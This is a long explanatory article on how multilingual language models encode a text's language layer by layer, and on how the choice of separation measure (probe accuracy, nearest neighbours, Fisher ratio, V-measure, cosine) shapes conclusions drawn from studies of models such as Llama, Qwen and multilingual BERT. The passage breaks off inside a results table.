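# How Large Language Models Represent the Language of a Text, Layer by Layer

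## Language as something a model represents

The Spanish sentence *La niña lee un libro en casa* and the Portuguese sentence *A menina lê um livro em casa* both mean that the girl is reading a book at home. A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A multilingual model will continue the first sentence in Spanish and the second in Portuguese. Since the continuations differ, the numbers the model computes to produce them must differ too. Where in the model is that difference, and what form does it take?

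*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), a study of how models come to recall facts across languages, proposes that a model will represent language strongly when language is informative (it helps predict what comes next) and extractable (easy to recognise from the text). Ordinary text usually meets both conditions, so there is reason to expect a model's representations to differ between languages. The same study links a strong language signal to a familiar failure, in which a model cannot recall in one language a fact it learned in another.

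### Layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, in which each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back. This sum is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Within each layer, attention moves information from token to token, and the MLP, which has many neurons, works on each token separately. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the prediction.

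The word *casa* is spelled the same in both sentences, so if the model keeps it as a single token, it starts from the same embedding in both, with nothing to distinguish Spanish from Portuguese. If its vectors differ in a later layer, attention must have carried that difference over from the earlier words, *niña* or *menina*.

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A language signal from layer 3 may therefore still be readable at layer 30, even if the layers in between don't use it. The stream also has no preferred coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get the same behaviour. So there is no particular reason for the 57th number in the vector to stand for Portuguese.

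Layer numbers are awkward to compare across models because models differ in how many layers they have. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026), which traces how models settle on a language while translating, therefore also gives relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. For example, layer 24 is at depth 0.75 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, and at 0.71 in Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34.

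### Concepts as directions

Researchers look for a direction rather than a single coordinate. Suppose someone records the residual stream at layer 16 for a thousand Spanish sentences and their Portuguese translations, which are called parallel sentences. If the vector shifts in roughly the same way from each Spanish sentence to its translation, whatever the sentence is about, that shift is a direction for the language.

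The general idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that researchers have used the term loosely. They distinguish a subspace version, in which the differences between paired examples all lie in one shared part of the space; a measurement version, in which a linear classifier can read off the concept; and an intervention version, in which adding a vector changes the concept. Earlier theoretical work unified the three, but its proofs cover only a model's last layer, so they don't support claims about the middle layers.

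More broadly, they argue that such claims mean little until one specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the data. One of their examples is a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Classifiers that tried to tell white pieces from black ones in its activations were only 62 to 75% accurate, while classifiers for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. The activations had encoded the board all along, but researchers had defined the concept in the wrong way. "Portuguese" could also be the wrong way to define a concept, and with pairs such as Russian and English, a classifier that seems to detect the language may only be detecting the alphabet.

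The simplest tool for reading a direction is a linear probe, a classifier that learns one weight per coordinate. It computes w·h + b for an activation h and converts the result into a probability, here the probability that the text is Portuguese. If the probe correctly classifies sentences it wasn't trained on, the language is decodable at the layer h was taken from. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a theoretical paper on why models might represent concepts linearly, gives a similar example, in which the log-odds that the output language is French are a linear function of the representation.

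A language vector can be computed without a classifier, by taking the difference between the average activations on Portuguese text and on Spanish text. With enough sentences, differences in topic should largely cancel, leaving whatever the sentences in each language have in common. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model runs is a form of steering.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more elaborate. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, a method for finding language features, give the usual form. An encoder multiplies the activation x by a learned matrix, adds a constant vector and sets negative values to zero:

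f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

A decoder then rebuilds the activation from what remains:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of the decoder's matrix is a direction, called a feature, and the matching entry of f is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards a close copy but penalises or caps the number of features active at once, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. On Gemma 3 4B, Qian and Scherrer used an SAE with about 262,000 features to rewrite vectors of 2,560 numbers, and only some 100 to 150 features were active at a time. Researchers hope that one or two features respond only to Portuguese. However, the copy is never perfect, and the features can't be used to study information missing from it.

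*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested all 28 pairings of eight Germanic and Romance languages in three current models. Most pairs had a stable direction. Even languages as close as Spanish and Portuguese separated, though more weakly than distant pairs. The framework that the study borrows describes the output end of a model, so the results don't show what happens in earlier layers.

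### The language being read and the language about to be written

In translation, "the language of the text" can mean the input language or the output language. If a prompt gives a sentence in Spanish and asks for it in Portuguese, the input language is Spanish, but the model needs to have selected Portuguese by the time it writes its first word. In ordinary text the two languages are usually the same, because Spanish mostly continues in Spanish. It is therefore hard to tell from monolingual text alone whether a study has found a representation of the input language or of the output language.

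Qian and Scherrer designed their experiments to separate language from content. Their translation prompts end with the name of the target language and a colon, and they intervene only on the residual stream at that colon. The colon belongs to no language, so any language signal it carries must come from elsewhere in the prompt. They use activation patching, in which they record the vector at the colon in one run, write it into another run at the same layer, and see how the output changes. When both prompts ask for the same target language, a patch cannot switch the output language, so any improvement in the translation must come from content. When the prompts share a source sentence but ask for different target languages, patching in the content signal would make no difference, so any effect must come from the choice of language.

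In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) took activations from a prompt that translates a word from German to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word from French to Chinese. This let them measure, at each layer, how likely the model was to produce either word's concept, and in which language. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) adds that the middle layers may solve the task in a language other than that of the prompt or the answer.

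Token position matters about as much as layer. Activations averaged over all the tokens of a Portuguese sentence mostly reflect the language the model is reading. The last token before an answer is a better place to look for the language the model is about to write.

### Why researchers use language as a test case

Much of the interest in steering comes from people who want models to be more truthful or less toxic, but these qualities are hard to label and harder to score. Language is far easier, since few people would dispute that a given sentence is Portuguese. FLORES+, the collection that Wong and colleagues draw on, covers over 200 languages and labels every sentence with its language. Its sentences are translations of one another, so a researcher can hold the meaning fixed and vary only the language, which would be difficult to do for honesty.

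A program can also check whether an intervention worked. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov et al., 2026), a benchmark for language steering, has the same 70 questions in each of 32 languages, with translations corrected by native speakers. For each target language, the model answers all 2,240 questions, and fastText, an automatic language identifier, counts how many answers are in that language.

An answer can be in perfect Portuguese and have nothing to do with the question, so the benchmark also has a second model grade relevance and combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. Identifiers can also be unreliable on short outputs in closely related languages. To tell Norwegian from Swedish, Qian and Scherrer counted letters that only one of the two uses (æ and ø in Norwegian, ä and ö in Swedish). Translation keeps meaning only roughly constant. Marinov and colleagues,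 who work with pairs of translated words, call them a practical proxy for a true intervention on language.

### What multilingual BERT showed

Several of these methods are older than today's text-generating models and were developed on multilingual BERT, a model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, found that a text's language adds a roughly constant shift to its representations. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, used this shift to change the model's output language. They computed the mean activation for each language at each layer, subtracted one mean from another, and added a multiple of the difference to every token of an English sentence as the model processed it. The model then produced tokens in French or Chinese,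 most of them word-for-word translations. A larger multiple switched more of the tokens, but the researchers reported that the translations were not of acceptable quality.

Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, measured how well mBERT's vectors separate by language at different layers. They took random words from transcripts of TED talks in many languages and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the vectors into as many groups as there were languages, without access to the labels. They then compared the groups with the true languages using V-measure, a clustering score on which 100% is a perfect match. The score was 35.5% at the embedding layer and 80.5% at the last layer. Romance languages overlapped at the embedding layer but were separate at the last, as were the Taiwanese and mainland varieties of Chinese. Some of the overlap at the embedding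 layer is almost unavoidable, because a word like *casa* has only one embedding and no grouping can put it in both Spanish and Portuguese.

They also searched for the directions responsible for the clustering by fitting a linear classifier for language, deleting the direction it relied on, and fitting another to what was left, for 20 rounds. The clustering score rose to 61.8% at the embedding layer and about 90% at the last layer when they kept only the deleted directions, and fell to about 11% at both when they kept only the remainder. Removing the language directions from both the activations and the output embeddings reduced the share of English words among the model's top 50 candidates for a word in an English sentence from 77% to 33%, but the top candidates remained about as close in meaning to the original word.

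The model did less well on the close pair, Spanish and Portuguese, in another test. It was given an English word and its translation, and had to fill in the blanked-out name of the translation's language. Its first guess was right 98.6% of the time for Greek, 50.3% for Spanish and 23.6% for Portuguese, and most of its wrong guesses were related languages.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to current models. The clustering comparison has only two points, so a curve that peaks in the middle would fit it as well as one that climbs steadily. Multilingual BERT also differs from today's text-generating models in its task. It fills in blanks using the words on both sides, whereas they predict the next token from only what came before. The final vector at *casa* is used to predict the word at that position in BERT, but the word after it in a text generator, so the last layers of the two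 serve different purposes. Current models are also trained on different data, which Qian and Scherrer describe as heavily centred on English.

### Four claims about a layer

Saying that a model "represents Portuguese at layer 20" could mean that the language is decodable there, so a probe can recover it from the activations. It could also mean that the languages are well separated, with Portuguese activations lying far from Spanish ones relative to the spread within each language. The second claim is stronger, and the first can be true without it. *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning* (2021) fine-tuned multilingual BERT on particular tasks and found that its activations no longer clustered by language, though a single-layer classifier could still tell the languages apart.

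The report could also mean that only a few units represent the language at layer 20, such as neurons or SAE features that are active mainly on Portuguese. Or it could mean that the model uses this representation, so that changing it changes what the model writes. Sometimes both are true. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wong and colleagues typically found fewer than five features per language, and removing the top two made the model worse at predicting text in that language while hardly affecting other languages (English was an exception).

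But Qian and Scherrer's results for Gemma 3 4B suggest that features that distinguish languages do not always control the output language. Around the middle of the model, replacing the whole vector at the colon token put 76 to 97% of outputs into English, while changing the language features they had identified left the figure unchanged at 0 to 5%. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured over 90% of the difference between close pairs such as Norwegian and Swedish, yet replacing the whole vector switched only 6 to 7% of outputs, compared with 0 to 3% without intervention. They tested only one token position there, so the model may still use the signal at others.

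## Measuring how well a layer separates languages

A claim that languages separate at a particular layer, such as layer 20, usually comes from a plot of scores against depth. To make the plot, a researcher runs sentences in known languages through the model, records one vector per sentence at each layer, and computes a score for how well each layer's vectors separate the languages. The shape of the curve depends on the score as well as the model, and two common scores can give opposite results on the same vectors.

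### Counting correct labels

The most common score is probe accuracy, the share of new sentences whose language a linear probe labels correctly. With several languages, the probe computes a number for each, z = Wh + b, and picks the language with the highest. Guessing would be right 20% of the time with five equally frequent languages and about 0.5% of the time with 204, so accuracies aren't directly comparable between studies that test different numbers of languages. Some studies instead report F1, which penalises both missing a language's sentences and assigning other sentences to that language.

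Nearest-neighbour accuracy involves no training. The researcher keeps a reference set of labelled vectors, finds the ones closest to a new sentence's vector, and gives the sentence the most common label among them. Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used 200 reference sentences in each of 204 languages (40,800 vectors) and looked at the 256 nearest by Euclidean distance. Since each language has only 200 reference vectors, at least 56 of the 256 neighbours must come from other languages, even if every language forms a tight, isolated cluster.

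Nearest-centroid assignment replaces the reference set with one average vector per language, the centroid, and gives each sentence the label of the closest centroid. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, did this with parallel sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French, using cosine distance. If the distance is Euclidean instead and there are two languages, with means μ₁ and μ₂, the rule comes down to choosing language 1 whenever

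(μ₁ − μ₂) · h > (‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₂‖²) / 2

This is a linear classifier whose weights are the language vector. A trained probe can do better because it can learn a different direction that puts less weight on coordinates where sentences in the same language vary a lot. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), one of the methods in *CLaS-Bench*, makes this correction explicitly by multiplying the difference between the means by the inverse of the within-language covariance matrix.

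Clustering agreement is the match between the true languages and groups formed without labels. V-measure, the score that Gonen and colleagues used on multilingual BERT, is the harmonic mean of two quantities, where L is the language, K is the cluster and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

homogeneity = 1 − H(L | K) / H(L)

completeness = 1 − H(K | L) / H(K)

Homogeneity is high if you can tell a sentence's language from its cluster, and completeness is high if you can tell its cluster from its language. Suppose k-means sorts equal numbers of Spanish, Portuguese and French sentences into three clusters, putting all the Spanish and Portuguese in one and splitting the French evenly between the other two. Homogeneity is then 0.58, completeness is 0.73, and V-measure, their harmonic mean, is 0.65. A probe trained on the same layer might still label all three languages perfectly.

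### Accuracy levels off while distance grows

None of these scores can exceed 100%, and that affects the shape of a curve. The Fisher ratio has no ceiling. For two languages measured along one direction, it is the squared distance between the means divided by the sum of the variances within each language:

F = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose the activations on Spanish and Portuguese text fall along a line in two bell curves, each with standard deviation s, and the means are d apart. The best classifier puts a threshold halfway between the means and is right with probability Φ(d/(2s)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

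| Distance between means | Best threshold is right | Fisher ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3s | 93.3% of the time | 4.5 |
| 6s | 99.87% of the time | 18 |
| 12s | practically always (about one error in a billion) | 72 |

Now suppose d is 3s at layer 5, 6s at layer 10 and 12s at layer 20. A researcher who plots accuracy will see a flat curve after layer 10 and report that the languages have separated by then. Another who plots the Fisher ratio from the same data will report that most of the separation happens after layer 10.

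*CLaS-Bench* reports that probe accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B is above 99% from layer 14 onward, but the Fisher ratio peaks at a later layer. In Martins and Dunn's study of Llama 3.2 1B, nearest-centroid assignment was right 98 to 99% of the time at both layers 8 and 16, even though their plots show the clusters overlapping more at layer 8.

A probe's loss, the quantity that training minimises, also keeps changing after accuracy has levelled off, because it falls as the probe becomes more confident in correct answers. But it is an unreliable measure of distance. Once the probe separates the training sentences perfectly, scaling up its weights is enough to lower the loss, so the final value depends partly on how long training ran and how strongly the researcher penalised large weights.

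The silhouette score falls somewhere in between. *LangGPS* (2025), a method for selecting multilingual training data, uses it to find examples that sit well inside their own language's cluster. If a is a sentence's average distance to others in its language, and b is its average distance to sentences in the nearest other language, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and levels off more gradually than accuracy. For the two bell curves above, it averages about 0.8 when they are 6 standard deviations apart and 0.9 when they are 12 apart. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) chooses layers for steering using another score, which is 1 minus the share of variance on the first principal component.

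### When content outweighs language

Distances between sentences reflect all their differences, most of which may be in content. For example, suppose four sentences on different topics are each written in both Spanish and Portuguese, and the activations have only two coordinates. The first coordinate is 0, 10, 20 or 30, depending on the topic. The second is 1 for Spanish and −1 for Portuguese.

A linear probe can label all eight vectors correctly from the sign of the second coordinate. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is 0%, because each sentence is 2 away from its own translation and at least 10 away from any other sentence in the same language. K-means with two clusters puts topics 0 and 10 in one and topics 20 and 30 in the other, so V-measure is also 0. Nearest-centroid assignment labels all eight vectors correctly, because the topics average out and the two language centroids, (15, 1) and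 (15, −1), differ only in the second coordinate.

The same thing can happen without a single dominant coordinate. Each vector in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the text generator that Lopo and colleagues studied, has 896 numbers. Suppose one number is 1 or −1 depending on the language, and the other 895 vary independently with content, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two sentences averages 1,790 from content alone and varies by about 85 from pair to pair. A difference in language adds only 4. A sentence's nearest neighbour would therefore be in the same language only slightly more often than chance, though a probe that relied on the language coordinate would make no mistakes.

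Lopo and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. Between the first and middle layers, the nearest-neighbour F1 score fell from 83.7 to 55.3, while the probe's fell only from 94.2 to 91.8. They suggest that nearest neighbours reflect the geometry more directly and that a trained probe may hide changes between layers. That seems right about the geometry, but we can't conclude that the model has lost language information by its middle layers, since the probe still recovers nearly all of it. More variation in content would produce the same drop in the nearest-neighbour score.

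*Language Discrimination Improves Linguistic Learning in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) uses "separability" for what a linear probe can recover, "segregation" for how often a vector's neighbours share its language, and "discrimination" for the result of an ABX test. The test takes two recordings in different languages and checks whether a third is closer to the one in its own language.

A related problem affects studies that compress the activations before measuring anything. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not include those that distinguish languages. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, trained some probes to recognise ten languages from the directions that held 98% of the variance, and others to do so from the remaining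 directions. Across long runs of layers in Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the largest BLOOM model they tested, probes on the high-variance directions did no better than chance, while probes on the remaining directions were 96 to 99% accurate. In some layers, two directions out of a thousand or more held 98% of the variance, so a two-dimensional PCA plot of such a layer would probably show the languages completely mixed.

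The choice of measure can change the conclusion about a whole model. In one comparison, a PCA-based score gave the share of tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own. It was 0.03 for both XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English. Another score used the five nearest neighbours in the full space, with 0 meaning that the languages are completely separate and 1 that they are completely mixed. It was 0.44 for XGLM and 0.15 for OPT.

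### Cosine similarity and the shared mean

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their length. Lopo and colleagues averaged it over pairs of parallel sentences, so a high value means that translations point in similar directions. *CLaS-Bench* instead reports the cosine between language vectors at each layer, and a low value means that the languages point in different directions.

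Activations also tend to share a large common component, which makes any two of them look similar. This is a form of anisotropy. In the 21 models that Holmström and colleagues compared, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers where languages mixed most.

Suppose the mean activation is (10, 1) on Spanish text and (10, −1) on Portuguese text. The cosine between them is 99/101, or about 0.98, which makes the languages look almost identical. Subtracting the shared mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

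Centring the means of two languages always makes them exact opposites, whether they started 2 apart or 0.002 apart, so a cosine of −1 between them isn't evidence of strong separation. With n languages whose centred means have equal length, the average cosine between pairs is always −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three languages and about −0.03 for 32.

A language vector is a difference between means, so the subtraction removes the component they share. The choice of baseline still affects the cosine between two vectors. If the means for Spanish, Portuguese and English were all equally far apart, the vectors from English to Spanish and from English to Portuguese would have a cosine of 0.5 because both start at the English mean. Cosines are therefore better for comparing which languages resemble each other than for judging how well a layer separates them, especially since they ignore the spread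 within each language.

Subtracting the same mean from every vector does not change Euclidean distances or the Fisher ratio. It can change which neighbours are nearest by cosine, but Holmström and colleagues found that it changed their nearest-neighbour score by only 0.003 on average. They recommend that studies report the average cosine between random pairs of vectors and the number of directions needed to account for most of the variance, so that readers can tell how distorted the space is.

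### Choices that shape the curve

A researcher has to combine a sentence's token vectors into one vector. Averaging them reduces noise. Suppose the means for single Spanish and Portuguese tokens are only one standard deviation apart, so that the best threshold classifies 69% of tokens correctly. The average of 25 independent tokens has a fifth of the spread, so the means are five standard deviations apart and the threshold classifies 99.4% of averages correctly. Tokens in a sentence aren't independent, so the real gain is smaller, but averages will still tend to make languages look better separated than single tokens do.

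In a text generator, the last token has the advantage of coming after the whole sentence, but its own identity can distort the measured accuracy in the earliest layers. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, applied probes to the final token of sentences in English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 20.0% at the embedding layer, which is chance level for five languages, and 99.8% after the first layer. They conclude that the first layer separates the languages.

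But we would also expect accuracy at chance if every sentence ended in the same token. Like *casa*, that token would carry no sign of the language before the first layer's attention. An average over all the embeddings roughly reflects how often each word appears, which is usually enough to identify a language, so a curve based on averages would probably not show such a jump.

The way a sentence's token vectors are pooled can affect a probe's score as much as the choice of layer. Lopo and colleagues also tested LaBSE, a sentence encoder trained to give translations similar vectors. In its last layer, their probe scored 70.9 on the average over tokens but 30.0 on the special first token that represents the whole sentence.

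Another problem is that vectors can be longer in some layers than in others. If every vector doubles in length, the raw distance between the means doubles too, though the languages are no better separated. The Fisher ratio, the silhouette score and the cosine stay the same. To remove differences in scale, Kim and Lee normalise each vector before applying the probe, and Martins and Dunn standardise the vectors separately in each layer.

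Standardising usually means giving every coordinate a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which does more than correct for length. In the example with four topics, it shrinks the gap between neighbouring topics from 10 to 0.89 and leaves the gap between the languages at 2. Every sentence's nearest neighbour is now in its own language, and the tightest split into two groups is by language. Nearest-neighbour accuracy and V-measure both rise from 0 to 100% on the same eight sentences.

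The choice of languages matters just as much. With equal numbers of sentences per language, a classifier that recognised only scripts would have an accuracy equal to the number of scripts divided by the number of languages. That is 40% for Kim and Lee's five languages, four of which share the Latin alphabet, and 50% for the ten in Holmström and colleagues' study, six of which use the Latin alphabet while the other four can be told apart by their characters. A high score on a set with many scripts is therefore weaker evidence that the model distinguishes languages.

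An average over language pairs can also hide late separation between close languages. Holmström and colleagues' ten languages form 45 pairs, only three of them between Romance languages, so the average would hardly change if Spanish, Portuguese and French separated late. Close languages also share some sentences, which no classifier can label reliably without context. Martins and Dunn give the example *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("this document will be published this week"), which is correct in both Spanish and Portuguese.

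Researchers also need to test a probe on sentences it wasn't trained on. A linear probe on vectors of 896 numbers can almost always fit any two-way labelling of up to 897 sentences, even a random one, so perfect accuracy on a training set that small isn't evidence that the layer separates languages. Testing on new sentences may not be enough if they come from the same articles as the training sentences, because the probe could learn that certain names appear only in the Portuguese text.

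Parallel sentences solve that problem, since every topic appears in every language, but they create another one for nearest neighbours. If the reference set contains translations of the test sentences, the closest match may well be a translation, as in the example with four topics. Lopo and colleagues avoided this by drawing their reference and test sentences from different parts of FLORES-200, an earlier version of FLORES+. But if the reference set holds the same 200 sentences in all 204 languages and content dominates the distances, the 256 nearest neighbours will mostly be one sentence in every language. Each language would then get one or two votes, so the vote would barely distinguish between them.

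## Recovering the language from each layer

Martins and Dunn argue that language-specific features lie throughout a multilingual model. *CLaS-Bench* places them mainly in the later layers. In an older view, which Martins and Dunn set out to challenge, these features are in the first and last layers, and the middle layers work with meanings common to all languages. A plot of language information against depth would be flat if Martins and Dunn are right, rising if *CLaS-Bench* is right, and U-shaped if the older view is right. Researchers have found all three shapes, sometimes in the same model.

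### Five languages at the last token

The widest survey of models comes from Kim and Lee, who trained probes on what they count as 268 layers in six models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Besides Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, they tested three models specialised in mathematics or reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For each of their five languages, the probe learned from the final-token vectors of 5,000 sentences and then had to label another 2,500. By their figures, accuracy rises by about 76 points between the embedding layer and the first layer, and it stays high in most of the models. These are the averages over the five languages, in per cent:

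| Model | Embedding layer | First layer | Average over layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0 | 99.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9 | 98.6 | 95.2 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17.8 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 96.6 |
| OpenMath2-8B | 20.0 | 99.7 | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| OpenR1-7B | 18.5 | 92.8 | 94.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.9 | 93.4 | 85.5 | 88.4 |

The paper's introduction gives the linear probes' average accuracy as 99.8%, which doesn't match these results. The six model averages range from 85.5% to 96.2%, and only Llama 3.1 8B reaches 99.8%, at its first and last layers. The averages may include the embedding layer, where the probes perform at chance, but excluding it would raise Llama's average only to about 98.6%.

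Most of the weak results are on Chinese, which is odd, since it is the only one of the five languages that doesn't use the Latin alphabet. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe labels 96.9% of Chinese sentences correctly after the first layer but only 59.2% after the last. In OpenR1-7B, accuracy on Chinese is 65.0% after the first layer and 88.7% after the last. Kim and Lee also trained small neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries between languages. On Chinese in GPT-OSS-20B, these networks scored 8.5 points higher than the linear probes, so some of the information is present in a form that a linear probe misses. In the other five models, the two kinds of probe differ by half a point or less on average. Kim and Lee don't explain why GPT-OSS-20B is different.

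As noted earlier, a probe would start at chance if every sentence ended in the same token, such as a full stop. The scores for individual languages suggest that something like this happened. This is an inference; Kim and Lee don't raise the possibility. If all the vectors are identical, the probe must give them all the same label, so in any one run it scores 100% on one language and 0% on the other four. The paper's 2,680 experiments work out at five runs per layer for each kind of probe, so each language's average would be a multiple of 20%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average is exactly 20% for every language. In OpenMath2-8B, it is 20% for English, 40% for French and German, and 0% for Spanish and Chinese, as we would expect if the probe labelled every sentence English in one run, French in two and German in two.

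The token probably isn't a full stop, because Chinese uses a different character for that and the probe would have picked out the Chinese sentences. It seems more likely to be a marker that the software adds to the end of every text. In the other four models the scores aren't multiples of 20, so the final tokens must vary, though not in a way that helped the probe. If this is right, the jump shows how quickly attention brings language information to a position that started with almost none. It isn't evidence that the embeddings lack such information, since most Chinese words already have different embeddings from most Spanish words.

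Kim and Lee also compared the model's vocabulary with the directions their probes learned. They assigned each token to the language whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to it, then checked what share of the tokens assigned to each language really belonged to it. For Chinese, the share was 3.9% in models trained mostly on English and 16.4% in models trained on both English and Chinese, which they take as a sign that training data shapes the geometry. However, a vocabulary with more Chinese tokens would give a higher share even if the assignments were random. The shares for Spanish, French and German were 2% or less, but the test for those languages relies on accented characters, so a word like *casa* wouldn't count as Spanish.

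### From three Romance languages to two hundred

Martins and Dunn chose a harder pair, Spanish and Portuguese, which share an alphabet and, by one estimate they cite, have vocabularies that are up to 85% cognate. In all four experiments, they use Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, and average over each sentence's tokens.

The first experiment used 400,000 sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. Each version was assigned to the nearest language centroid. Across all 16 layers, the lowest score for any language was 96.5%, for Spanish at layer 2. In a repeat with TED talks, the lowest was 92.1%, for French at layer 3, and every language scored at least 97.5% from layer 9 onward. Scores dip slightly at layer 8, about where the older view would predict, but they are lowest near the start.

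The experiment shows that the language is easy to recover at every layer, but it doesn't support their conclusion that language, rather than content, is the main factor organising every layer. As in the earlier example with four topics, a Spanish sentence can be nearer to the Spanish centroid than to the Portuguese one and still be nearest of all to its own translation.

For the second experiment, they collected 70 sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as *Vi algo importante esta semana* ("I saw something important this week"). Native speakers of each language, who didn't speak the other, confirmed that every sentence was valid in their own. Each also had unambiguous versions, in which an opening sentence in Portuguese, Spanish or French came before it. Martins and Dunn then checked which Europarl centroid was nearest. The table gives the results for the ambiguous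 sentences at selected layers and, in the last column, the share of unambiguously Portuguese texts that were nearest the Portuguese centroid:

| Layer | Ambiguous, nearest Portuguese | Ambiguous, nearest Spanish | Ambiguous, nearest French | Portuguese, nearest Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 16.9% | 83.1% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 77.5% | 22.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 11 | 1.4% | 98.6% | 0% | 87.3% |
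| 14 | 0% | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 32.4% | 67.6% | 2.8% |

Martins and Dunn read this as a preference for Spanish that grows in the later layers. The results at layers 9 to 14 support this reading, since 75 to 99% of the ambiguous sentences there are nearest the Spanish centroid, though layer 8 shows the opposite preference. But the last three layers are hard to interpret. At layers 14 and 15, every unambiguously Portuguese text is nearest the French centroid, and at layer 15 every unambiguously Spanish text is too.

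The paper doesn't discuss this result, which may arise because the centroids come from parliamentary speeches while the test sentences are short and adapted from the news. If the difference in style or length shifts all the vectors the same way, by more than the gap between the languages, sentences could end up near the wrong centroid. The 99% scores in the first experiment wouldn't reveal this problem, because its sentences and centroids came from the same corpus. So a centroid that works almost perfectly on one kind of text may fail on another, at least in this model's last layers.

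In the third experiment, Martins and Dunn measured how far the opening sentence shifts the vectors of the ambiguous one. They averaged only the ambiguous sentence's vectors, so the words were identical with and without the opening, and any shift had to come from attention to the context. French openings caused the largest shifts, as one would expect, since nothing in the ambiguous sentences was French. Portuguese openings caused larger shifts than Spanish ones, which fits the idea that the model already placed the ambiguous sentences closer to Spanish.

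They then looked at the 100 coordinates in each layer that were most informative about the language. In several early and middle layers, the shifts after Portuguese and French openings were concentrated in those coordinates, but the shifts after Spanish openings were not. In the later layers, the shifts after Spanish openings were weaker in those coordinates than in the others.

The movement was smallest in the first and last layers, and Martins and Dunn suggest that these layers already contain more language information, leaving less for the context to add. A simpler explanation for the first layer is that attention has acted only once by then, so the opening has had little chance to affect the words that follow. The second experiment supports this explanation, since texts that began with a French sentence were nearest the French centroid only 15.5% of the time at layer 1, but 94.4% at layer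 4 and 100% at layer 5.

The fourth experiment comes closest to a general test. Martins and Dunn trained a linear probe (logistic regression) at each layer to recognise about 200 language varieties, with 5,000 samples of each. Macro F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for each variety, was 0.91 at layer 1 and stayed between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer.

Scores for individual languages moved in opposite directions, which the average does not show. Spanish rose from 0.93 at layer 1 to 0.97 in the middle of the model, and Portuguese from 0.93 to 0.96. Asturian, a close relative of both, fell from 0.88 to 0.84. English dropped to 0.88 at layers 10 and 11 before recovering to 0.93. Thai, the only language in the set written in the Thai script, stayed at 0.99 or above. Hindi never rose above 0.77, because the probe confused it with other languages written in Devanagari. The middle layers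 of this model are therefore among the best places to recover the language of a text when that language is well-resourced, as Spanish is.

### The dip in the middle

Lopo and colleagues measured only the first, middle and last layers, but they used two classifiers and three test sets. Besides FLORES-200, they used NTREX-128, a set of translated news texts, and NusaX, which covers mainly local languages of Indonesia. The F1 scores for Qwen2.5-0.5B were:

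| Test set | Classifier | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | Linear probe | 94.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| FLORES-200 | Nearest neighbours | 83.7 | 55.3 | 71.7 |
| NTREX-128 | Linear probe | 91.4 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| NTREX-128 | Nearest neighbours | 86.1 | 54.7 | 81.9 |
| NusaX | Linear probe | 95.6 | 87.1 | 88.8 |
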